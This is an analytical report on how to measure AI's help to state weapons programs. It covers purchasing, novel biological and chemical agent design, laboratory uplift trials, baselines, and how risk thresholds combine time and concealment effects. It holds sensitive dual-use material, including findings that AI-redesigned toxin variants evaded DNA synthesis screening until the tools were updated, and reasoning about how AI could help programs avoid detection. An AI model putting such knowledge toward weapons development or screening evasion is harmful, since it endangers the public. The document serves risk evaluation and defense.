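AI's effect on a program's purchasing can be measured by changes in the share of controlled items the program obtains, the delay for each item, and the staff hours per order. An analyst would list what the program needs, then estimate all three with and without AI. An item should count as obtained only if it works.

| Invented program that needs 40 controlled items | Without AI | With AI |
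|---|---|---|
| Staff hours per order | 20 | 5 |
| Average delay for the 30 items it can get either way | 8 months | 7 months |
| Items obtained | 30 | 31 |

The staff save three-quarters of their time, but the program still lacks nine items. If any of those nine is essential to running its plant, AI has only saved the program salaries. But if the extra item was the only one preventing the plant from running, it could be worth more than all the hours saved.

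The average delays with and without AI have to cover the same items, because otherwise a program that uses AI to obtain harder items can look slower. Suppose the 31st item arrives after 38 months with AI. The average delay with AI over all 31 items would then be 8 months, the same as without it, even though every comparison favors AI.

### Can a model evaluation test this?

An evaluation can measure whether AI reduces the staff hours that purchasing takes. Researchers could ask participants to prepare lawful orders for a fictional company, give half of them an AI system, and time how long each group takes to produce a correct set. The participants would not need to buy anything controlled, because the clerical work is much the same for ordinary industrial equipment.

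An evaluation can't measure the share of items obtained nearly as well. That share depends on how real sellers, banks and licensing officers respond, and a simulated seller will only be as careful as the researchers make it. Sending deceptive orders to real companies would be more realistic, but it could break the law and would waste the time of people whose job is to catch real offenders. The new evaluations Anthropic announced with its September report cover targeting and weapons engineering, not procurement.

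Monitoring how people use a model can reveal things that an evaluation cannot, such as who is buying and for whom. But Anthropic found this kind of activity particularly hard to detect because the requests "seem individually mundane". Thousands of companies ask for quotes and look up suppliers every day, so a developer has to notice a pattern across many requests, or a document that reveals the purpose. A developer also learns only about the cases it detects among its own users, and it can't monitor a weapons program that runs an open-weights model on its own computers.

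Even perfect monitoring would not show whether the goods arrived. Investigators have traditionally learned that from seized shipments, informants and recovered hardware, and they would still need those sources to find out whether purchasing offices that use AI obtain more goods than those that don't.

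## Is designing a new agent a different kind of help?

Export controls rely on lists, which can include only what is already known, and most vaccines, treatments and detectors are likewise designed for known threats. A novel agent is a biological or chemical agent that differs from known ones in ways that matter for harm or defense, so it might get past some of these protections. Anthropic's current threshold for expert teams names only one outcome, a novel agent. Whether that is sensible depends on whether a novel agent differs in kind from a known weapon obtained sooner or for less money.

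### The case for treating novelty separately

If AI saves a program time, cuts its costs or raises its output, the program gets the same weapon sooner, more cheaply or in larger amounts. Other governments can still prepare, because doctors know the symptoms and laboratories have tests. A novel agent could make much of that preparation useless. In the worst case, it could also do more harm than any agent in past arsenals, which faster work on a known agent could not achieve. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* warns that AI could help create entirely new toxins, as well as variants that current diagnostic tests would miss.

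An unfamiliar agent can stay off treaty lists for decades and still be identified quickly in a laboratory, as a case that didn't involve AI shows. In 2018, attackers in Britain used a nerve agent from a family that Soviet chemists had developed decades earlier. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical meant as a weapon, but its declarations and routine inspections depend on lists, and members did not add this family until 2019, more than twenty years after the treaty took effect. British scientists still identified the agent within days.

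### What governments have wanted from these weapons

Skeptics reply that states already had agents lethal enough for their purposes. Cross and Carus know of only one large-scale use of biological weapons since 1900, by Japan against China in the Second World War. Smaller attacks achieved little or nothing. Past programs' main difficulties were keeping agents potent and delivering them, and a deadlier agent would not have helped with either.

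This reply is strong for battlefield weapons but weaker for covert ones. Cross and Carus think biological weapons are useful because it is hard to prove who used them, and they find that assassins who used such weapons always chose toxins. AI can already design toxins, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), an assessment by a body that advises the US government on science. A security service might therefore want a toxin that doctors would not recognize, even if its country's army had no use for one. Such a weapon might kill only a few people, far below the COVID-19 scale in Anthropic's threshold. An agent can be harder to defend against without being capable of greater harm, so an evaluator should judge the two separately.

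AI could also make governments more interested in starting biological weapons programs. Cross and Carus describe how influential scientists persuaded several governments to start biological programs with only vague ideas about their military use. If AI made new agents seem feasible, such advisers would persuade governments more easily.

An agent that spreads from person to person also threatens the country that made it. Cross and Carus argue that COVID-19 made this obvious and that a deliberate release would serve nobody except perhaps an apocalyptic group. A secretly developed agent also wouldn't work well as a deterrent, because the government would have to announce it and admit to breaking a treaty. Rivals would then start work on defenses, and the agent would begin to lose the advantage of being new.

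These are good reasons for a government not to use such an agent, but the Soviet program worked on contagious diseases anyway. Nor do they prevent accidents. In 1979, a release from a Soviet military facility killed dozens of people downwind, although the agent did not spread from person to person. A contagious novel agent could escape in the same way, even if its makers never intended to use it.

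### Design is the first of several steps

After designing an agent on a computer, a program still has to make it, test it, produce enough of it and deliver it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that AI-generated designs may not be viable. US policy also treats designing an agent differently from making one. Rules that the White House issued in July 2026 cover plans to make certain dangerous agents first designed on a computer, but they don't prohibit purely computational work unless it involves an entity of concern, such as certain foreign countries.

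The table uses invented percentages to show how much the later steps matter. Each is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones have, and multiplying the percentages gives the chance of a usable weapon.

| | Design | Testing | Production | Delivery | Usable weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2% | 30% | 50% | 40% | 0.12% |
| AI helps with design | 40% | 30% | 50% | 40% | 2.4% |
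| AI makes design certain to succeed | 100% | 30% | 50% | 40% | 6% |
| AI helps with design and testing | 40% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 4.8% |

With AI's help on design, the program is 20 times as likely to end up with a usable weapon, but it still fails more than 97 percent of the time, so the skeptics are right that design help alone leaves the chance low. The twentyfold increase could still be very important if the result would be a catastrophe. Doubling the chance of success in testing then adds another 2.4 percentage points, slightly more than the design help did. A model that gives moderate help at several steps may therefore be more dangerous than one that excels at design but can't help with later steps.

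Novelty can also make the later steps harder. *From prompts to genomes* points out that the less a design resembles anything natural, the less existing evidence helps predict how it will behave, and the more testing it needs. If an unfamiliar agent had only a 10 percent chance of passing its tests, the second row's total would fall from 2.4 to 0.8 percent. A program that chose a known agent could rely on decades of published data.

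### Why nuclear weapons have no close equivalent

A new nuclear design might be lighter or more efficient, but it would still need one of the same few fissile materials and cause harm in the same ways. The largest jump in destructive power came with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. A state that builds one today is acquiring a known type of weapon, so AI could mainly affect how soon it succeeds and how much it spends.

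A new warhead design would also not defeat the main defenses. Nuclear defenses include no counterpart to the vaccines that a new biological agent might overcome, and inspectors look for nuclear material and the plants that make it, whatever the weapon's design. The closest equivalent to a novel agent would be a new way of producing fissile material that inspectors did not know how to recognize. But its benefits would be better concealment or lower cost, which evaluators can already measure separately.

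Chemical weapons fall between the two. Chemists can create new toxic molecules, as the Soviet program did, but a chemical agent does not reproduce. The amount a program makes and delivers limits the harm, so a new agent weakens defenses more than it raises the worst possible death toll.

### What AI has designed so far

In the best-known chemical example, researchers at a drug-discovery company reported in 2022 that their model had proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. Some were known chemical weapons and others were new. The researchers never made any of them. The presence of known weapons suggests the model's predictions had some basis, but it doesn't show that the new molecules would be as toxic as predicted, or that anyone could make them, store them or use them as weapons.

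For biology, the National Academies assessed three design tasks in March 2025. The table sets their judgments beside later results.

| Design task | National Academies, March 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single molecules, such as toxins | Possible now, with harm probably limited to the local level | A test with harmless proteins found it hard to keep a protein working while making it unrecognizable to updated screening |
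| Changes to an existing pathogen | Perhaps possible for very specific features, but data are scarce | – |
| A new virus from scratch | Beyond any available tool, with no known data to train one | Working viruses that infect bacteria |

In 2025, King and colleagues used AI to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that 16 of the viruses worked in the laboratory and differed substantially from known ones. *Phage Therapy in Plant Disease Management* credits the team with the first viable genomes of this kind.

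This does not quite contradict the National Academies, because King and colleagues used a small natural virus as a template. The National Academies mainly doubted whether AI could predict how a virus causes disease or spreads, and success with viruses that infect bacteria, which don't cause disease in people, is little evidence that it can. Still, the result was a large step for a field that had nothing like it a few months earlier.

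The National Academies expected their assessment to become outdated. They recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the government decides in advance which developments should lead it to reassess the risk. One such development was a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus". King and colleagues had to test their designs to learn which ones worked, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the result was predictable. The National Academies also advised watching for new datasets, because a model usually can't learn to design a property until somebody has measured it in many examples. Evaluators can track new datasets without testing anything dangerous.

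General-purpose models have also become harder to rule out as a source of help. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It can no longer give that assurance for its current models. That is weak evidence that the current models would help a state, but it means older test results no longer justify confidence.

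Evidence from actual users is harder to interpret. The virus researcher who got mainly clerical help from Claude is one of five cases in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. Most of the five had links to state institutions or funding, but Anthropic did not assert intent to harm in any of them. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

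### DNA screening before and after a fix

One defense against novel biological designs, the screening of DNA orders, has been tested fairly thoroughly. Laboratories often order custom DNA from companies, many of which check whether an order resembles a sequence from a known dangerous organism or toxin. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes these checks as limited tests that can rule out known threats and their close variants. A protein with the same function but a different sequence might get through.

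In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern on a computer, producing more than 70,000 variants. Existing screening tools could not reliably detect these variants. The companies that make the tools then updated them.

| | Share of variants detected |
|---|---|
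| One tool before the update | About 23% |
| Average after the update, all variants | 72% |
| Average after the update, variants judged more likely to work | 97% |

The first two figures come from eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* and the third from the team's preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. The first row describes a single tool, so comparing it with the averages would exaggerate the improvement. The gap between 72 and 97 percent is less worrying than it looks because many of the missed variants would probably not work as proteins.

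But the 97 percent figure relies on computer predictions of which variants would work. As Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* explains, the team made no physical proteins, so nobody knows how many variants would keep their function. The true detection rate for dangerous variants could be lower if some of those predicted to fail would actually work. And if many of those predicted to work would fail, the threat was smaller than the original result implied.

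Later work is mostly reassuring. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler et al., 2026) tested four updated tools under harder conditions. Two performed well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved on earlier results. The paper also cites a laboratory study, using harmless proteins as stand-ins, which suggested that the AI tools tested may not yet be good enough to produce proteins that both keep their function and escape updated screening.

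They expect this protection to weaken as design tools improve. If AI could produce working proteins with almost no resemblance to natural ones, screening for resemblance would no longer work. Researchers have begun developing tools to predict what a sequence does, but none is ready for use.

Screening also matters less for a state than for an individual, because a government may be able to make DNA in its own laboratories. In November 2026, the White House announced a policy that requires everyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from certified suppliers, the Congressional Research Service reports. The policy could make legitimate research safer, but it does not bind a foreign weapons program. For assessing such a program, the study is more useful as evidence about defenses in general. It shows that new designs can evade a defense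 that looks for resemblance to known threats, and that defenders could fix much of the problem once they knew about it.

### What evaluators could measure safely

An evaluator can test design skill on harmless proteins. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an AI system that designed proteins to bind to seven chosen targets. They reportedly bound 3 to 300 times as strongly as proteins from earlier design methods. Claude has also designed such proteins without human guidance, and experiments confirmed that they worked. These results show design skill, but they don't measure uplift for a state, whose experts would already have specialized design tools.

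A better comparison would give two groups of experts the same harmless task and the same tools, but let only one group use the new model. The evaluator would count how many designs work and record how much each differs from anything known. This table gives invented results.

| Similarity to known proteins | Working designs per 100 tested, existing tools | Working designs per 100 tested, with the new model |
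|---|---|---|
| Close | 60 | 66 |
| Distant | 20 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 3 |

If a third of the designs came from each row, the overall success rate would rise only from 27 to 33 percent, even though the rate for the most novel designs tripled. Existing defenses are least likely to recognize those designs. Reliably detecting a rise from 1 to 3 percent would take about 770 tested designs in each group, which an automated laboratory could manage for proteins whose activity is easy to measure.

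The same study could check the model's predictions against laboratory results. If the model gives each of 100 designs an 80 percent chance of working, about 80 should work. If only 20 did, a program would need four times as many tests as the model implied to get the same number of working designs. A program with reliable predictions could discard bad designs before making them and would need fewer tests.

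Success in designing harmless proteins would not show that a model could design a pathogen, because a pathogen's behavior depends on many interactions with the body, while a binding protein only has to stick to its target. Evaluators should not test dangerous designs to find out whether a model can do this, because a successful test would create the kind of pathogen they want to prevent.

Expert judgment can assess some of what experiments can't. Specialists could rate how much a model would help at each step, from design to delivery, and say where a team would still need a rare expert. They should report the steps separately, since an average could hide a step where the model is useless. Much of their detailed reasoning would have to stay secret, but a developer could publish the ratings and how much the specialists disagreed.

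### Why months and dollars don't fit

The number of months saved can't measure AI's help to a program that could never have designed the agent on its own. If another program would have taken 15 years without AI and takes 5 with it, AI saves 10 years, but a government can't tell from that figure whether its vaccines will work against the agent.

Harm is even harder to convert. In the invented chain of steps, help with design raised the chance of a usable weapon by 2.28 percentage points. Suppose two analysts accept this figure, but one thinks the agent would do 10 times as much harm as a known weapon and the other thinks it would do 1,000 times as much. In expected harm, the increase is equivalent to about 0.23 known weapons for the first analyst and about 23 for the second. Their estimates differ by a factor of 100 even though they agree about everything AI does, and nobody can measure the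 harm because the agent does not exist.

Part of a novel agent's advantage can be measured as the time defenders need to identify it and develop a test, vaccine or treatment. AI could also shorten that time, and the National Academies recommend that the US government fund AI tools for designing countermeasures. If defenders needed 12 months without AI and 5 with it, a novel agent would keep its advantage for 7 fewer months. But a fast-spreading disease could do much of its harm within those 5 months, and a poison used once in an assassination would need only a few hours to kill.

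## What kinds of study could measure these effects?

Evaluators have to rely on indirect evidence from exam questions, volunteers, civilian projects and the misuse that developers catch, because nobody can run a secret weapons program once with AI and once without to compare the two. The table shows what six kinds of study can measure for each of the five results. A dash means that the study can measure little or nothing for that result.

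| Design | Time | Cost | Output | Concealment | Kind of weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | – | – | – | – | Knowledge needed for design |
| Controlled trials with individuals | Hours saved per task | Staff hours per task | Working products per person | How often analysts find simulated programs | Success rate on harmless designs |
| Long team exercises on harmless projects | Finishing date of one stage | Spending on that stage | Yield from fixed equipment | Clues that the project leaves for outsiders | Success rate from design through testing |
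| Structured expert estimates | Task lengths for a whole program | Rough savings by stage | Rough gains by type of plant | Chance of discovery | Chance of success at each step |
| War games | How leaders use the months saved | What they spend the savings on | Whether they want more weapons | How rivals react to suspicions | Whether leaders want a new agent |
| Monitoring of real use | Time spent on visible tasks | Clerical work that AI takes over | – | – | Attempts, but seldom results |

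Long team exercises come closest to a state's situation, but they are also slow and expensive.

### Question sets and written plans

Question sets are cheap enough to repeat for every new model, but good answers don't always lead to good laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on computer-based biology problems for up to 13 hours. Those with AI beat expert baselines on several tests. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. AI helped novices far less in a real laboratory.

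Written plans are closer to real work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 527 non-experts planned attacks in invented scenarios, with or without a pre-release model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, was worth at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they improved an existing one. Only the uplift on radiological plans met this standard.

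A state program usually has plans already, so the results for improving an existing plan are more relevant to it. But nobody carried out any of the plans, and the grading rule would not work for experts, because no model can add a full point to a plan that scores 9.5 out of 10 without AI. The nuclear scenario was about smuggling material rather than building a weapon, so the lack of substantial uplift there is almost no evidence about a government's program.

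### The 2026 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned half to use the internet and leading AI models from mid-2025, and the other half to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence, with goals but no instructions.

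Only 4 of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters, more than doubling it, or anything in between. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

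Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical similar task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is higher than the main result because the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The AI group also completed more of the intermediate steps and succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. AI probably gave novices a modest benefit, but the trial was too small to confirm it.

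The trial provides little evidence about expert teams. A specialist can spot wrong answers more easily than a novice and is more likely to know what to ask next. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that many of them needed to see basic techniques that a state's technicians already know. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and the models it used are now more than a year old.

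### A trial for expert teams

A trial for experts would need different participants, more time and another outcome.

Participants should be whole teams, with specialists, technicians and a manager. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) notes that studies of lone individuals don't cover uplift to groups or institutions. Researchers would have to assign AI to entire teams rather than to individual members, because colleagues share what they learn. Real weapons scientists won't volunteer, so staff from civilian laboratories would have to stand in for them. Teams with and without AI would both need the specialized software that a state would have anyway.

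Participants in the 2026 trial had 39 four-hour sessions, or about four working weeks in total. A team exercise should last long enough for experiments to fail and the team to try again, which could take six months to a year.

Researchers could give each expert team a harmless project, such as improving the yield of an industrial enzyme, and record how long the team took, how much it spent and how much its final process produced. Completion would be a poor outcome to measure because almost every team would finish.

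### Why small effects are hard to detect

Expert teams vary a great deal in how fast they work. Suppose teams without AI take 12 months on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much they differ) of 4 months. The number of teams needed in each group is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4² / d²

Here d is the true saving in months. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the saving.

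| True saving | Teams needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 6 months (50%) | 7 |
| 3 months (25%) | 28 |
| 1.2 months (10%) | 175 |

With six people per team, detecting a 10 percent saving would occupy 2,100 specialists for most of a year. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5 percent for new claims, which would raise the requirement to about 296 teams per group.

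A more realistic trial might have five teams in each group. Its margin of error would be nearly 6 months, so a measured saving of 3 months would be consistent with a true effect anywhere from a loss of almost 3 months to a saving of almost 9. A report that such a trial "found no significant uplift" would be accurate but would provide very little evidence about whether AI saved time.

Researchers can use fewer participants if the same people work both with and without AI. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) detected a significant time saving with only five participants, who tried to reproduce the computer-based results of 20 research papers. But it could not establish whether AI helped more in some fields than in others, or whether the reproductions were correct. In the invented example, a study of about 44 teams could detect a 10 percent saving if a team's times on two similar projects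 were closely related (a correlation of 0.75). Each team would have to complete two projects, though, and might do better on the second because of practice.

A small study can also show how AI helps or hinders people. Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot at Los Alamos with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The laboratory confirmed a successful product from three of the five people with AI and two of the five without it, which is no evidence of a difference. But in earlier sessions, the researchers noticed that the AI kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. They argue that such studies should aim for detailed description rather than statistical significance. For expert teams, closely observing a few projects would at least show which tasks AI speeds up. An analyst could then include those time savings in a schedule for a whole program.

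### Task length as a stand-in for labor

Tests of AI alone are faster than trials with people, but they give only an indirect estimate of the labor saved. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

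METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. To measure a horizon, evaluators need tasks long enough that the model fails about half of them. If a model completes nearly every task in the test, evaluators can tell that its horizon is long but not how long.

Even an accurate time horizon does not measure how much labor AI saves. Suppose a model succeeds half the time at a task that takes staff 12 hours, and staff need 2 hours to check each attempt. If they redo the failed attempts themselves, they spend an average of 8 hours per task (2 + 0.5 × 12), so AI saves them 4 hours, not 12. It would save less if staff discovered a mistake only in an experiment months later. METR's tasks are also mostly software work, where a computer can often check the result immediately. So although time horizons are good evidence of how quickly models are improving, they are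 poor evidence of how many laboratory or plant staff a program could do without.

### Expert estimates and war games

Expert estimates can cover an entire program, including parts that nobody could safely test, but they can be far off. Before the results of the 2026 laboratory trial were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 percent of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 percent with it. Both predictions were too high, and AI did not measurably change the completion rate.

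Structuring how experts give their estimates can reduce such errors. Each expert should estimate how long every task would take with and without AI, and give a range for each estimate, before hearing the others' views. Organizers can also ask for estimates on civilian projects with known results and give more weight to experts whose ranges contained the right answers. In Gupta and colleagues' study, an additional expert graded any plan on which the graders' scores differed widely.

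War games can suggest what leaders would do with AI's help, such as whether they would use six saved months to finish sooner or to run more tests. Players take the roles of a government with a secret program, its rivals and inspectors, and respond to one another's moves. The organizers have to decide beforehand how much AI helps, so a game can't measure that. If they ran the same scenario with and without the extra six months, differences in the players' choices would suggest how much that time matters.

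### Speed, scale and depth

Developers can also study how people use their models. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic describes uplift as how much more harm was caused with AI than without it, and judges it in cyber operations by speed, scale and depth. One group of criminals went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. A third group, including two undergraduates, found previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

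Speed roughly corresponds to how long a weapons program takes, and scale to how much it produces. Depth is closest to the kind of weapon it can build, since both concern whether people can do something they otherwise couldn't. None of the three corresponds to cost or concealment, so an evaluator would have to add those.

The evidence from cyberattacks applies less well to weapons programs than the categories do. A cyberattack can succeed within hours, and investigators can count its victims. Once attackers have working software, using it on thirty targets takes little more work than using it on one, whereas a weapons program can't copy an enrichment plant. Speeding up one task may also save a weapons program no time overall. Anthropic judges that some of these cyber campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. It has no control group to test that judgment, but it can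 compare the campaigns with a long record of past attacks. Researchers studying weapons programs would also lack a control group, and they would have few past cases to compare.

Monitoring can also prove that a kind of misuse happens but not that it is rare, because some cases go undetected. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so they can't provide an average. The people it catches may also be less careful than those it misses. Even finding no cases would be weak evidence that there were none. If three weapons programs used a model and the developer had a 20 percent chance of noticing each, it would notice none of them about half the time (0.8³ = 51 percent).

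### Uplift compared with what?

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful uplift as the help a model gives beyond "what conventional tools already enable". But AI is becoming a conventional tool. The table shows how much the measured uplift depends on the choice of baseline, using a hypothetical project that takes a team 18 months with a new model.

| Baseline | Months without the new model | Uplift in months | What the figure shows |
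|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30 | 12 | How much AI matters in total |
| Tools available in 2023 | 27 | 9 | How much has changed since 2023 |
| Today's best open-weights model | 20 | 2 | What access to this model adds |

All three figures are correct, so a threshold of "six months of uplift" can't be interpreted without a baseline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that many capability thresholds don't specify whether the comparison group can use AI.

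A baseline that moves with the market can hide the total effect of many small gains. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run uplift studies, and one called this a "boiling frog" problem. Stelling and colleagues raise the related concern that standards could weaken across the industry when companies measure risk relative to their competitors.

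A fixed baseline avoids this but becomes harder to recreate every year. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants may use it after hours. Hong and colleagues blocked AI for their internet group, yet 4 of its 76 members admitted using it occasionally. A chemist who has relied on AI for three years may also work more slowly without it than they did in 2023, which would make the new model look more helpful than it is.

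The model can also change during a study. Participants in the 2026 trial received two newer models during their eight weeks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) estimates that time horizons double roughly every four months. At that rate, the best models at the end of a year-long team exercise would have horizons eight times as long as those at the start. If the researchers kept the original model throughout, their result would describe a system that was already a year old, but if they let teams upgrade, they couldn't tell how much each model had contributed.

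## Which dimensions should a threshold track, and how can they be combined?

Suppose studies show that a new AI model would shorten a secret weapons program by 10 percent and lower the rate at which outsiders discover such programs by 20 percent. Together, these modest changes could raise the program's chance of finishing undetected by about half. Whether a threshold would require stronger protections for this model depends on which of these effects the threshold covers and how it combines them.

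### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits how likely and how severe the resulting harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a model must not increase, by more than a set number of percentage points, the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. Other industries already have such limits. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

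In principle, a risk threshold could cover all five results that AI might change in a weapons program, because each matters only if it makes harm more likely or worse. But nobody can estimate the risks of AI reliably, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use a risk model (a map of the steps from a capability to harm) to work out which capabilities would push risk above that limit, and base their decisions mainly on those capabilities.

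The period over which a company counts harm matters a great deal for state programs. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months may suit the yearly business cycle, but they point out that developing a biological weapon could take longer and so fall outside that period. If a state needs five years to build a weapon, a 12-month period would miss almost everything AI did for it. A threshold for states needs to cover a longer period or count progress toward a weapon as well as harm.

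### Four tests for including a dimension

A dimension belongs in a threshold if it passes four tests:

- It changes expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability.
- Evaluators can measure it, at least roughly, before the model's release.
- It does not count a gain that another dimension already covers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, apply a similar rule to the steps in their risk models.
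- Protections would respond to it, meaning that a developer or government could do something to reduce the effect.

| Dimension | Changes expected harm? | Measurable before release? | Overlaps with other dimensions? | Would protections respond? | Place in a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Yes, if the saving is on the critical path | Partly, by timing tasks and recalculating a schedule | With cost and the total chance of discovery | Partly, because much of the help is ordinary engineering | In a combined estimate |
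| Cost | Seldom, except near a spending limit | Roughly | With time and output | Little beyond what other dimensions would trigger | Reported, but with no trigger |
| Output | Yes for an arsenal, little for a first weapon | Poorly, because plants adopt AI slowly | With cost | Partly, for the same reason as time | In the estimate for states with working plants |
| Concealment | Yes | Poorly, through simulated programs | With time, unless measured per year | Yes, because inspectors can adapt | In a combined estimate, as a yearly rate |
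| Kind of weapon | Possibly more than any other | Partly, with harmless designs and expert ratings | Little | Yes, because developers can restrict specialized help | A separate trigger |

Some of these judgments are debatable. Concealment is hard to measure, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that AI has no effect on it, and a wide range of estimates would be more honest. Cost rates worst overall, but if savings let a program finish sooner or expand, an analyst can count them under time or output.

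Replacing specialists and helping with purchases don't appear in the table because they are means rather than results, but they can still be useful for testing. Murray and colleagues use "key risk indicators", which are measurements that stand in for quantities nobody can observe directly. A test of whether a model can replace a rare specialist could be one such indicator.

### How two moderate changes add up

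Consider an invented program that needs T = 5 years and that outsiders discover at a rate of r = 0.3 a year, which gives about a 26 percent chance of discovery in any one year. If the rate is constant and discovery always stops the program, the chance that it finishes undetected is:

P = e^(−rT)

| What AI changes | Years needed | Discovery rate per year | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
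| Nothing | 5 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Time, by 10 percent | 4.5 | 0.30 | 26% |
| Discovery rate, by 20 percent | 5 | 0.24 | 30% |
| Both | 4.5 | 0.24 | 34% |

A rule that required a 25 percent change in any one dimension would not flag this model, but it would flag a model that only cut the time by 25 percent, even though that would raise the chance only to 32 percent. The rule fails because the chance depends on the discovery rate multiplied by the time, and the two moderate cuts reduce that product by 28 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.8).

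### Four ways to combine dimensions

The next table applies four rules to three invented models that would help the same program in different ways. The rules require stronger protections in these cases:

- **Any one dimension:** the time or the discovery rate falls by at least 25 percent.
- **All together:** both fall by at least 15 percent.
- **Weighted score:** the average cut is at least 15 percent, with 80 percent of the weight on time and 20 percent on discovery.
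- **Final outcome:** the chance of finishing undetected rises by at least 10 percentage points.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in time | 10% | 30% | 15% |
| Cut in discovery rate | 20% | 0% | 15% |
| Chance of finishing undetected (22% without AI) | 34% | 35% | 34% |
| Any one dimension | No | Yes | No |
| All together | No | No | Yes |
| Weighted score | No (12%) | Yes (24%) | Yes (15%) |
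| Final outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three models help the program by almost the same amount, but only the final-outcome rule treats them alike.

**A threshold that triggers on any one dimension** is easy to explain and enforce, and it catches a very large effect that an average could hide. But it tends to miss combinations of several moderate effects. Lowering the bar to 15 percent would catch all three models, but it would also catch a model that only cut the time by 15 percent, which would raise the chance to just 28 percent. More tests also mean more false alarms. If a harmless model has a 5 percent chance of failing each of five independent tests, it has a 23 percent chance of failing at least one.

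**Requiring all dimensions to improve together** produces few false alarms. This rule suits steps that a program cannot do without, such as making a weapon and delivering it, and Murray and colleagues multiply the probabilities of such steps. But a program can benefit from saving time or improving concealment alone. A model that halved the program's time without affecting the discovery rate would raise the chance of finishing undetected from 22 to 47 percent, but it would not meet this threshold.

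A weighted score counts moderate effects, but the result depends on the weights. With equal weights, all three models would score exactly 15 percent.

Nuclear engineers have faced the same problem. In its *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011), the Generation IV International Forum, a group of countries that develops new reactors, compares ways a state could misuse civilian nuclear facilities to get a weapon. It uses six measures: technical difficulty, cost, time, type of fissile material, probability of detection, and how efficiently inspectors can use their resources. The Forum decided against merging them into a weighted score. Weights would require strong and possibly wrong assumptions about what a government wants, such as how many years of delay it would accept to avoid detection.

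Instead, the forum recommends comparing routes in pairs and ranking one below another only if it is worse on every measure. Regulators could do the same with AI models. If a new model helps more on every dimension than a model that already needs stronger protections, the new model needs them too, and nobody has to choose weights. But this method can't rank Model A against Model B, because each helps more than the other on one dimension.

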